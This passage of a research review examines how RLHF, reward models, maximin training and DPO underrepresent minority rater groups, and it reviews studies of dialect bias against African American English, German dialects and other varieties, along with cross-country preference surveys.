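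Amplification can also be useful. If every rater chooses the correct answer 80.4% of the time and errs otherwise, a policy that gives the correct answer almost every time is better than one that reproduces the mistakes. Slocum and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite research attributing much of this to random error. They accept that giving the majority's choice some extra weight then works like a majority vote that removes errors from the data. But the formula contains only the pooled share, so training removes a minority's considered preference along with the mistakes.

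### Difference and opposition

For two answers, the alignment gap that Chakraborty and colleagues defined does not need a bound. If π is the shared policy and π_u the best policy for group u alone, the gap is exactly

$$\beta\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_u(y)}.$$

Suppose again that the majority chooses A 90% of the time and the starting model gives A and B equally often. The table shows the gap, in points on the minority's own score scale, for a 12% minority with milder or stronger disagreement.

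| Minority's chance of choosing A | Its shortfall when β = 1 | When β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (prefers A less firmly) | 0.09 | 0.00002 |
| 50% (indifferent) | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 10% (prefers B) | 1.38 | 2.20 |

When β is 1, the minority loses something whichever way its preferences differ from the majority's. Under strong training, a group that merely prefers A less firmly loses almost nothing, because a policy trained for that group alone would also give A nearly every time. The indifferent group still loses 0.07, all of it from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The group that prefers B loses 2.20 points, the full difference between its scores for the two answers.

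In that last case, the majority's shortfall is 0.04 when β is 1 and practically zero when β is 0.1. A policy that gave each answer half the time would leave both groups 0.51 short when β is 1. This would be much better for the minority but would raise the average shortfall across everyone from 0.20 to 0.51.

The results differ in how much disagreement between groups they require. Any difference between two groups is enough for Feffer and colleagues' less-than-proportional share, the two-group case of Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, and Li and colleagues' lemma about the smaller group's larger error. The Borda result and the amplification formula apply to any pooled choices, whether or not the raters fall into groups. A minority loses every dispute under honest averaging only if its tastes are exactly opposite to the majority's. It can be shut out by strong policy training as long as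 the groups prefer different answers to the prompt and the majority's answer leads in the pooled choices.

Groups can often prefer different answers without having opposite tastes. In Feffer and colleagues' model, a 12% minority whose tastes are unrelated to the majority's disagrees with the majority on half of all pairs of answers and loses 91% of those disagreements.

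## Experiments with minorities built into the data

That 91% comes from an idealised model, and real training might treat a minority better or worse. Researchers test this with a planted minority, a group with known preferences opposed to the majority's. They generate choices for two groups, such as one that wants simple answers and one that wants technical answers, then mix the choices in a chosen ratio and train a model on them. They score the model separately by each group's standard and repeat the experiment with different ratios.

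If researchers change only the ratio between the groups, a large and steady decline in the smaller group's results must come from its size. With real users, scarce training text or missing raters could also cause the decline. Because the researchers know what each group wants, they can measure how much each group loses.

### One reward model for two planted groups

Chakraborty and colleagues ran an early set of these experiments alongside their theorem about single reward models. The smaller experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. The majority, who made up 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority, the other 20%, preferred short ones. After ordinary RLHF with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

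Short, positive reviews would have suited both groups, since the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment. The minority was still poorly served, which suggests that a single reward model can fail to reflect a small group's preferences even when satisfying them would hardly affect the majority.

The larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated three pairs of rater groups, with opposed instructions for the two groups in each pair. In the first pair, one group preferred answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In the second, one group preferred concise answers and the other very informative ones. In the third, one group preferred friendly, funny answers and the other unfriendly ones.

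Chakraborty and colleagues used the first pair to measure how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. They also trained policies for all three pairs and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those Tulu 2 gave before this training. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained policy won by a group's own standard. The table averages the win rates over the three pairs.

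| Majority to minority | Reward-model accuracy, majority | Reward-model accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy for the minority happens by the time the minority has shrunk to a third of the raters. By then, accuracy has fallen from 70.4% to 48.8%, slightly worse than chance, and it falls more slowly after that. A minority can therefore lose most of its influence while still making up a third of the raters.

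A developer could easily miss this. The test set contained equal numbers from each group, so overall accuracy fell from 68.6% at a ratio of 1:1 to 56.8% at 10:1. If the test set had matched the training mix, overall accuracy at 10:1 would have been 68.9%, and the reward model would have looked as good as it did at 1:1.

The win rates are less certain because the test used only 50 prompts. If each prompt counts once, the standard error is about seven points for a single win rate and about four for an average over three pairs. A win rate below 50% means that the minority would have been better off with the model as it was before this training, and the averages are below 50% at every uneven ratio. The drop from 52.9% to 45.4% could partly be chance, although the minority did worse at 10:1 than at 1:1 in all three pairs.

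### How closely planted groups resemble real ones

Planted groups are much more uniform than real ones. Simulated raters who prefer simple answers all prefer them on every prompt and for the same reason. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) uses seven planted personas, each with a favourite kind of music and a distinct writing style. Real dialect speakers vary more in what they want from a model.

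Even groups with opposite instructions agree on some pairs of answers. When they disagree on a pair, a single reward model is right for exactly one of them. If both groups were tested on the same pairs, the model's accuracies for the two groups can add up to more than 100% only because of pairs on which the groups agree. At a ratio of 1:1 the accuracies add up to 137%, so the groups must agree on at least 37% of pairs. The gap between the accuracies can come only from pairs on which the groups disagree. It reaches 30 points at 10:1, so they must disagree on at least 30% of pairs.

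A real minority might disagree with the majority much less often than the planted one. Suppose a reward model predicts the majority's choice 72% of the time on every kind of pair. If a group disagrees with the majority on one pair in ten, the model would predict that group's choices about 68% of the time. The 42% accuracy for the planted minority therefore probably overstates the average harm to such a group across all its requests. The loss could still be severe on the few requests where the group wants something different.

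GPT-4 both made the choices and judged the finished answers. Its idea of a good answer for a PhD student may differ from a real student's, and the test could not detect the difference because the same model set the standard for both steps. Style is also easy for a model to label. A small cultural community's views on how to describe a funeral would be much harder to imitate from a one-line instruction.

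### Finding the groups

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting raters into groups, then training one reward model per group and a single policy for whichever group is doing worst.

The sorting uses expectation–maximization, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. Here the unknowns are which raters belong together and which reward model fits each group, and either would be easy to find if the developer knew the other. The algorithm starts with rough reward models, then alternates between assigning each rater to the model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to its assigned raters.

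1. **Assign the raters.** For each rater, the algorithm takes the probability that a reward model gave to each of her choices and multiplies these together. It does this for every reward model and puts her in the group whose model gives the largest product.
2. **Refit the reward models.** It trains each reward model again, using only the choices of the raters in its group.

It repeats these steps until the groups settle. In symbols, rater h goes to the group

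$$u(h)=\arg\max_{u}\prod_{i\in h}\sigma\big(r_u(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_u(x_i,y_i^{-})\big),$$

where the product covers all of her choices and r_u is the reward model for group u.

Suppose one reward model assigns a 90% probability to a rater choosing the dialect answer, and another assigns 10%. Eight dialect choices out of ten are about 530,000 times more probable under the first model. If 12% of raters belong to the dialect group and everyone makes only one choice, about 45% of the people sorted into that group would be majority raters who happened to pick dialect. With ten choices each, a majority rater has less than a 0.2% chance of being sorted into it.

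The method therefore needs a record of who made each choice, and preferably many choices from each person. The developer also has to set the number of groups in advance. In the Tulu 2 experiment, with two groups of equal size, the algorithm had placed every rater in the correct group after four rounds. That is encouraging, but each simulated rater followed one of only two instructions.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to sort raters into groups, and it worked less well. They simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed and 20 technical, and grouped them by the average content and length of the answers they chose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the match with the true groups was only 0.44. Separate reward models still predicted choices better than a single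 one, with an accuracy of 67.9% against 46.9%. The paper describes one group as the majority, but all three were the same size, so the harm it measured came from conflicting tastes and not from being outnumbered. The experiment was also very small, with 971 choices, and did not train a policy.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that choices between two answers can give too little information to separate hidden groups of raters, and that choices among three may be needed.

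### Training for the worst-off group

The last stage uses maximin, the rule of choosing the policy under which the worst-off group does best. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In each round of training, the algorithm calculates the average score that each group's reward model gives to the policy's answers, then adjusts the policy to raise the lowest average. If another group then has the lowest average, the algorithm switches to raising that group's score.

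In the film-review experiment, maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. With Tulu 2, the average win rate over the three pairs was 56.6% for one group and 57.2% for the other. The groups in the maximin run appear to have been equal in size, so the second figure is best compared with the 52.9% that the same group got from a single reward model at a 1:1 ratio, rather than the 45.4% it got as a 10:1 minority. The gain of about four points is no larger than the likely error. The Tulu 2 experiment therefore gives good evidence that a single reward model neglects a small group, but little evidence about whether maximin corrects this.

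The rule also depends on comparing scores between groups, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not support. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged. But that group would look five points better off, and maximin might never optimize for it. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the starting model, which removes the added constant. This still assumes that a one-point gain is worth the same to both groups.

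### When the worst-off group is also rare

A separate reward model protects a minority only if the model is accurate, and a small group supplies few choices to train it on. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Under maximin training, the minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and approached the majority's only when that share reached about 20%. This is a weakness of the method because groups smaller than that are the most likely to need help.

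The remedy that Mukherjee and colleagues propose relies on groups having some tastes in common. Before scoring an answer, a reward model turns it into a long list of numbers, its features. Ordinarily, each group's reward model has to learn a weight for every feature from that group's choices alone. Mukherjee and colleagues add a layer that combines the features into a few shared traits. All raters' choices help to train this layer, and each group then needs only its own weights on the traits:

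$$r_u(x,y)=\big\langle \phi(x,y),\,B\,w_u\big\rangle.$$

Here φ is the list of features, B is the shared layer and w_u holds group u's weights. GPT-2 produces 768 features, and the film-review experiment used two shared traits, so a minority's choices had to determine only two weights instead of 768.

Mukherjee and colleagues support this with a bound on the error in each group's reward model. When groups learn separately, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of choices from that group, so a 1% minority has a bound about ten times wider than the whole population would. They state that with the shared layer, every group's bound shrinks with the total number of choices. This can't be right as it stands, because a group that had made no choices would then have an accurate reward model. Other people's choices can help the model learn the traits, but learning the weights that set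 a minority apart still requires that minority's own choices.

They tested the method on three tasks. For film reviews, the majority now wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For school mathematics problems, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correct answers, but otherwise the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted long, tutor-style explanations. In the dialogue task, the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and somewhat about helpfulness, while the minority cared only about helpfulness.

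The researchers compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the groups' true scores. The table shows how many percentage points the shared layer added to the minority's win rate, relative to maximin with separate reward models.

| Minority's share | Film reviews | Mathematics | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +3.9 | +9.8 | +1 |
| 5% | +0.8 | +20.4 | not tested |
| 10% | +3.5 | +17.5 | +2 |
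| 15% | not tested | −5.6 | not tested |
| 20% | +7.5 | −8.9 | not tested |

The gain of up to 20% reported in the abstract is the best of the eleven results, and the average is just under five points. In mathematics, the two groups had little in common except a modest preference for correct answers. The shared layer helped small minorities a great deal there, but it made results worse for minorities of 15% and 20%. This is probably because a group of that size has enough data for its own reward model, and using traits learned mostly from the majority then makes that model worse.

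Some of the large gain at 5% may also reflect an unlucky run of the older method. With separate reward models, the minority's average score in mathematics was 0.239 at a share of 1% but only 0.137 at 5%. More data should not lower the score, so chance differences between training runs probably contributed to the drop.

The film-review experiment suits the new method because the researchers gave both groups a preference for brevity, but the result at a minority share of 1% is still useful. The shared layer raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for the policy trained on true scores, and raised the majority's from 0.445 to 0.693. When the minority's reward model is poor, maximin can optimize for the wrong target, so the majority loses out without any benefit to the minority.

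A different problem arose in the dialogue task, where the majority had the lower average score, so maximin prioritized the majority. A rule that favors the worst-off group protects a small group only when that group scores lowest on the scale the developer uses.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the original maximin method as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences. Their description applies to research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the method among several proposals and cautions that some of this work remains "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

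### What maximin costs the majority

How much one group loses when maximin helps another depends mainly on whether an acceptable compromise exists. A short, positive review pleases both people who want brevity and people who want praise, so maximin can help one group with little loss to the other. But no single answer satisfies both groups if a prompt has only a dialect answer and a standard one, and the groups prefer opposite answers. If their preferences are equally strong and their scores are on the same scale, maximin gives each answer half the time.

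Maximin gives everyone their preferred answer 50% of the time, whether the minority is 12% of people or 1%, because the rule ignores group size. With a split of 88 to 12, people would get their preferred answer 88% of the time on average under winner-take-all and 79% under proportional turn-taking, which is Guinier's remedy. Compared with Guinier's remedy, maximin therefore gives a small minority its preferred answer much more often and everyone else theirs much less often.

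It also makes the choice of groups very important. If the sorting step finds a third group made up of careless raters who choose at random, their reward model will give all answers nearly the same score, so no policy can please them much more than any other policy. If their score happens to be the lowest, training will keep optimizing for people who have no preference instead of for the other groups.

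In some of the experiments, the majority did worse. In the mathematics task with a 5% minority, the shared layer raised the minority's win rate from 4.9% to 25.3%, but the majority's fell from 30.4% to 9.5%. The older method had in effect favoured the majority, and better information about the minority let maximin work as designed. In film reviews, the majority's win rate fell at three of the four shares, even where its average score rose. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a high majority win rate may just be a sign of bias towards the majority. Even if so, the fall in the mathematics task is a loss for 95% of the raters, and someone has to decide whether the gain for the other 5% justifies it.

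In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) used less artificial groups. They trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to match the survey answers of different countries and of demographic groups in the United States. A separate model predicted each group's answers, so the target was still partly synthetic. They compared maximin with a plain average of the groups' scores and with their own method, which gives more weight to groups that have been doing badly but always gives the others some weight. Each group counted once, whatever its population.

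When a model with 3 billion parameters had to rank answers as American groups would, the worst-off group scored 0.009 higher under maximin than under the adaptive weights (0.294 against 0.285), but the average across groups was 0.065 lower (0.434 against 0.499). On another task using the same survey, maximin had the better average for the smallest model.

With the country data, the adaptive weights did better than maximin even for the worst-off country. They gave it a higher score in all three models, both when the models predicted how opinion was divided and when they ranked the answers. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to maximin discarding the other groups' scores at each step, which can stall learning. Countries agree about many survey questions, so the discarded scores probably contained information that would have helped the worst-off country too.

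## Tests of trained models with dialect speakers

Experimenters know what a planted minority wants because they chose it. With real dialects, researchers usually present the same content in a standard and a non-standard dialect and compare the model's scores or answers. If the versions match well, any difference comes from the dialect. It is harder to tell whether the difference arose because dialect speakers were outvoted, because the raters included too few of them, or because the pretraining data had too little dialect text.

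### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models on African American English (AAE), which they call African American Language. They started from RewardBench, a test set in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. People judged which answer was better for some items, while for others a strong model's answer was assumed to be better than a weak model's. They removed the items that contained code, which left 1,843.

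A program then translated the prompts and answers into AAE using ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is", and ten spelling rules that imitate pronunciation. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In earlier checks, AAE speakers had found each grammar rule at least 91% accurate. Speakers who checked the spelling rules rated them 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.0 for sounding natural.

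On average, the reward models scored the better answer higher about 78% of the time in standard English and about 74% of the time in African American English (AAE). All 17 models did worse in AAE, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin. On a question about a PIN, one model gave its highest score to a refusal in standard English but to the answer "1234" in AAE.

The reward model in the Tulu 2 experiment predicted a small planted minority's choices far less well, but the two tests measure different things. Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer remains better after translation, so their test does not measure AAE speakers' own preferences. A reward model that had seen little AAE would lose accuracy on that test even if all raters wanted the same thing.

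Another of their tests is closer to a contested prompt. They gave each reward model a prompt in AAE and two versions of the same answer, one in AAE and one in standard English. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Because a reward model's scores depend on the prompt, it could have learned to prefer AAE answers when the prompt is in AAE, but none of these models had.

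The models may have given the AAE answers lower scores partly because the translations were bad. One translated answer refers to "deh owner of deh device". A classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAE gave the better answers an average of 0.06 before translation and 0.10 after, compared with 0.39 for AAE that people had written. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 of those human-written texts against standard versions. Six reward models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. Most of these texts were tweets, scored without any prompt, so they are weak evidence of how the models would score a well-written chatbot reply in AAE.

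The same classifier found hardly any AAE in the public data used to train these reward models, with average scores of 0.05 to 0.08. This fits a shortage of dialect in the data better than it fits outvoting, because raters can't reject dialect replies they never see.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) changed only the dialect of the question, kept the correct answer fixed, and found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Scores were higher when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in AAE. These differences were all small, and they may not matter much for training, which compares answers to the same prompt. If a reward model takes half a point off every answer to a dialect question, the deduction cancels out. Comparing two replies to one prompt, as Mire and colleagues did, is therefore a better guide to what a policy will learn.

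### Finished models

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) used text by native speakers instead of translations. They sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted how many of each variety's distinctive features the replies kept. The replies kept 78% of the features of standard American English and 72% of those of standard British English. They kept 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian and 10% for Kenyan, but only 2% to 4% for Irish, African American, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English. British spelling, however, appeared in 45% of the British users' messages but only about 5% of the replies to them.

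Native speakers then rated replies to their own variety. Compared with speakers of the two standard varieties, speakers of the other eight rated the replies as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending, and as showing 9% less understanding of the message. However, AAE speakers did not find the replies more stereotyping, and replies to varieties other than standard American English generally came across as more respectful. The messages differed in content and formality between varieties, which may account for some of the gaps.

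Fleisig and colleagues found that the model kept more features of varieties spoken in more populous countries, and suggest that it was trained on more text in those varieties. That is plausible, but a larger population could also supply more raters. Testing a finished model can't show which explanation is right.

A model may also be prejudiced against people who write in a dialect, even when it isn't answering them. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the same message in two accents. The researchers gave 12 language models a text in African American English (AAE) or standard English, without mentioning race, and measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent".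 The adjectives most associated with AAE were more negative than any that American studies had recorded about African Americans since 1933. When the prompt named the racial group instead, most models gave positive adjectives.

The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. The models convicted a defendant in 68.7% of cases when his statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They sentenced a convicted murderer to death in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard English. Several of these models, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, had never been trained on human choices between answers, so raters could not have caused the prejudice in those models.

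Those models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with dialects. Yang gave reasoning problems in AAE and standard English to several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all did worse in AAE. In tests of nine smaller open models, rewriting a problem in AAE lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by about one point at most.

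*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Alemannic, with their standard German versions. All the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made decisions biased against them. Naming the dialect increased the bias, whereas naming a racial group had reduced it in the American study. Bui and colleagues report that more than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect, so even a large group can get worse treatment.

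### Before and after preference training

Some developers release a version of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a gap first appears. If it is already present after pretraining, the raters didn't cause it. If it first appears after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, voting between answers can't be the cause, but the developer's choice of whose answers to use may be. A gap that appears or widens during preference training is consistent with outvoting, but also with a lack of dialect-speaking raters.

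There is fairly strong evidence that models handle dialects less well from the start. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English (AAE) makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets. Yang found that nine models fresh from pretraining typically gave each token, or piece of a word, a little over half as much probability in AAE as in standard English. In the finished versions, splitting the text into single characters did not close the accuracy gaps, so the way models divide words is not the main cause.

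Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI also trained on human feedback. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the average rating of the adjectives the models linked to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named. The rating of the adjectives linked to African American English (AAE) barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Human feedback therefore seems to have improved the model's associations with the named group with little effect on its prejudice against the dialect, though the two models may also have differed in other ways.

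Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) removed much of that doubt in *Aligning to What?* by doing the training themselves. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Anthropic's public preference data using three different methods, none of which much changed the model's overall pattern of associations with AAE. This pattern was more mixed than in the older models, since Llama 3 linked AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits.

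Training on the preference data translated into AAE also left the pattern largely intact. This is a limited test of more inclusive data. If both answers in every pair are in AAE, the model learns which content to prefer but not that a dialect reply is better than a standard one. The choices also still come from the original raters.

Tests of how well models understand speakers gave different results. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) used transcripts of a game in which one person describes a secret word and another guesses it. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English, and a model had to guess the word from the transcript. Before further training, the models guessed 5% to 8% of words correctly, with little difference between dialects. The table shows how many percentage points supervised fine-tuning added for two models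 built on Mistral 7B.

| Model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Results improved for every group, and most for Americans. Across the models tested, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1 points. Later preference training had a much smaller effect. It significantly improved results for American English in one of these models and made no significant difference in the other.

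Most of the gap therefore appeared before any rater had chosen between answers. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may not have caused it either. A model that gets only one word in twelve right can barely play the game, so a weakness in Indian English would hardly show in its score. Fine-tuning could have revealed a difference that already existed after pretraining.

The same study found that training meant to produce English-language assistants improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested and never significantly reduced it. One set of example answers was 13% non-English, apparently by accident, and the model trained on it improved in all nine languages. But on a separate question-answering test, every finished model lost accuracy in Bengali. The partly non-English set contained only 71 Bengali examples among more than a million.

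Ryan and colleagues also found that the finished models agreed more with American survey answers, relative to those from Jordan, China and Nigeria, than the pretrained models had. But a reward model's bias didn't always carry over to the chatbot trained with it. Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans do in polls, while Starling itself ranked them roughly as OpenChat, the model it was built on, had. Questions about countries were probably rare in Starling's preference training. The preference for standard English that Mire and colleagues found in reward models might likewise have little effect on a model whose training includes little dialect.

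### Which stage makes replies standard

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten open models from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to DPO. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in six other varieties, including British English, AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety, ignoring phrases copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all.

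In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training with DPO. Slightly more than half of the fall came from preference training. The score for AAE was only 0.022 after pretraining and practically zero after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training could hardly lower it further. Measured by replies alone, British users lost more during preference training than AAE speakers did.

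When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo-2 to reply in the user's variety, it used AAE features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with less than 1% by default. *DiaLLM* (2026) starts from the premise that later training can't add dialect that a model didn't learn in pretraining. OLMo-2 already had at least some AAE grammar but rarely used it unless asked. These rates don't measure the quality of the replies, and Fleisig and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to imitate a variety increased stereotyping in its replies.

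Since everybody ends up with standard replies, Kou and colleagues also examined what training was pushing the model towards. They took two replies with the same content, such as "your sister, who keep dragging you" and "your sister, who keeps dragging you". If Δ(x, y) is the change in the log-probability per token of reply y to request x during a training stage, their measure is

$$\big[\Delta(x_d,y_d)-\Delta(x_d,y_s)\big]-\big[\Delta(x_s,y_d)-\Delta(x_s,y_s)\big],$$

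where d marks the dialect version and s the standard one. A positive value means that training favoured the dialect reply more for a user who writes in dialect than for one who writes standard English. For AAE the value was negative during DPO in nine of the ten models. In the OLMo-2 model above it was −0.018 per token. For a reply of 100 tokens, that makes training about six times less favourable to the dialect reply when the user writes in AAE than when she writes in standard English.

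British and Australian spelling did better than AAE and Singlish in all ten models, once the researchers adjusted for reply length and for how likely each reply already was. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo-2 model showed the reverse. The researchers chose this analysis after registering their original plan. In the planned analysis, the difference was in the same direction in nine models but was statistically clear in only two.

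Preference training probably affects dialects unequally, but it doesn't seem to create the inequality. The order in which models accommodated different varieties was already similar after pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning changed the models in the same direction as DPO.

The inequality can also arise without human voters. According to Ryan and colleagues, three of the ten models, Zephyr and two versions of Tülu 2, come from families that learned from GPT-4's choices instead of people's, and all three had negative values for AAE. Nobody had outvoted dialect speakers in that data, although GPT-4 may have learned the majority's preferences earlier. Preference data also depends on side-by-side comparisons, which may make the bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when models compare a tweet in AAE with its standard version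 than when they rate each alone.

Dialect was also rare in the preference data. Kou and colleagues' detectors found it in 0.81% of prompts for one model and 0.64% for another. To test the effect of more dialect data, they repeated DPO on a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, adding pairs in which an AAE or Singlish reply was preferred to its standard counterpart. When these pairs made up 14% of the data, the model was no more likely to use dialect features that the pairs hadn't taught. At 33%, the score rose by 0.043 on average.

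This resembles the experiments with planted minorities, where a small share of the data also had little effect. But here the added pairs were diluted more than they were contradicted, because most of the other pairs probably compared two standard replies and so gave no evidence against dialect. At 33%, training also produced too much dialect. Users who wrote standard English began to receive some, and some Singlish replies had several times as many dialect features as the request. Kou and colleagues avoided this by adding pairs that also penalised excessive dialect and dialect sent to the wrong users. Replies then moved towards the user's variety without a detectable increase in dialect for everyone else.

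In five deployed chatbots, Nigerian Pidgin fared better than AAE, though both are low-prestige varieties. Nigerian Pidgin scored between 0.116 and 0.502, while AAE scored at most 0.009. None of the open models scored above 0.046 for Nigerian Pidgin after this training. The companies don't release intermediate versions of their chatbots, so outsiders can't tell which stage produced the difference.

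### Whether dialect speakers want dialect replies

Dialect speakers can be outvoted on the language of a reply only if they want something different from the majority, and many don't. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, a 2024 survey of German dialect speakers, 71% favoured voice assistants that can understand dialect, but 34% thought chatbots that answer in dialect would be useful. If dialect speakers were 12% of users and shared these views, about 4% of all users would be dialect speakers who find such a chatbot useful.

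It also matters how colloquial the dialect is. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared replies written in dialect as a user might write it with replies that left out the dialect's more colloquial features. Majorities in all six groups preferred the less colloquial replies, from 53% for Indian English to 99% for Irish English. Several speakers said the more colloquial replies were too informal for an assistant.

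AAE speakers have similar reservations. One AAE speaker in the study by Fleisig and colleagues was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAE. *Finding A Voice* (2025) found that AAE speakers gave low ratings to text chatbots that wrote in AAE, but preferred spoken chatbots with an African American voice and subtle AAE features. A reward model that scores written replies higher when they use standard English may therefore match many AAE speakers' preferences for text, but would still be a bad guide to what they want from a voice assistant.

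These preferences may partly reflect how badly current models imitate dialects, or a lifetime of hearing that dialect doesn't belong in writing. Some dialect speakers would still like dialect replies, and they would be outvoted even if only dialect speakers voted. None of these tests recorded what dialect speakers chose as raters for a real preference dataset, so none can show directly that the majority outvoted them.

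Dialect speakers' wish to be understood is different, because other users have no reason to oppose it. If a model misunderstands a question in Bavarian, the most likely fix is to train it on more Bavarian text, including example answers in Bavarian.

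## Surveys and rating records from cultural communities

Several projects, including two large public datasets and a small study in Malaysia, have recorded who chose which answer, which the dialect tests did not do. These records can help show whether cultural groups prefer different answers and whether the same people are in the minority each time.

### Preferences within and between countries

The largest survey suggests that people's preferences for answers to everyday requests vary more within countries than between them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests from a list of 60, such as one for productivity tips, and picked the best of four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, a model made by Meta,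 where most of the researchers work. The researchers selected the other three to express different values.

Most of these sets of answers used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer 0 if it was at one end of its scale, 1 if it was at the other and 0.5 if it was balanced, then averaged the scores of the answers each person chose.

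These scores varied widely within every country, but their distributions were similar across the five countries. In the World Values Survey, the same scales do distinguish countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because they used ordinary, non-political requests. How important God is in someone's life, for example, may have little bearing on how they want to organise their week.

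Some of the variation within countries is probably chance, because the scores rest on few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 requests used the two scales, or roughly seven per scale. The main analysis also left out every case where a person picked the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, so the typical American had about three choices per scale. Three choices are weak evidence of anyone's lasting tastes. If every American had picked at random among the other three answers, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

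The same exclusion affects another of the survey's findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's scores, because nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. But this calculation leaves out every case where someone preferred a model's ordinary answer, so it probably overstates how many people the models fail.

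The excluded choices also differed by country. Americans picked the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The model's default suited Indian participants least often, possibly because of its values, its style, or the Hindi translation that half of them read.

### PRISM and its 75 countries

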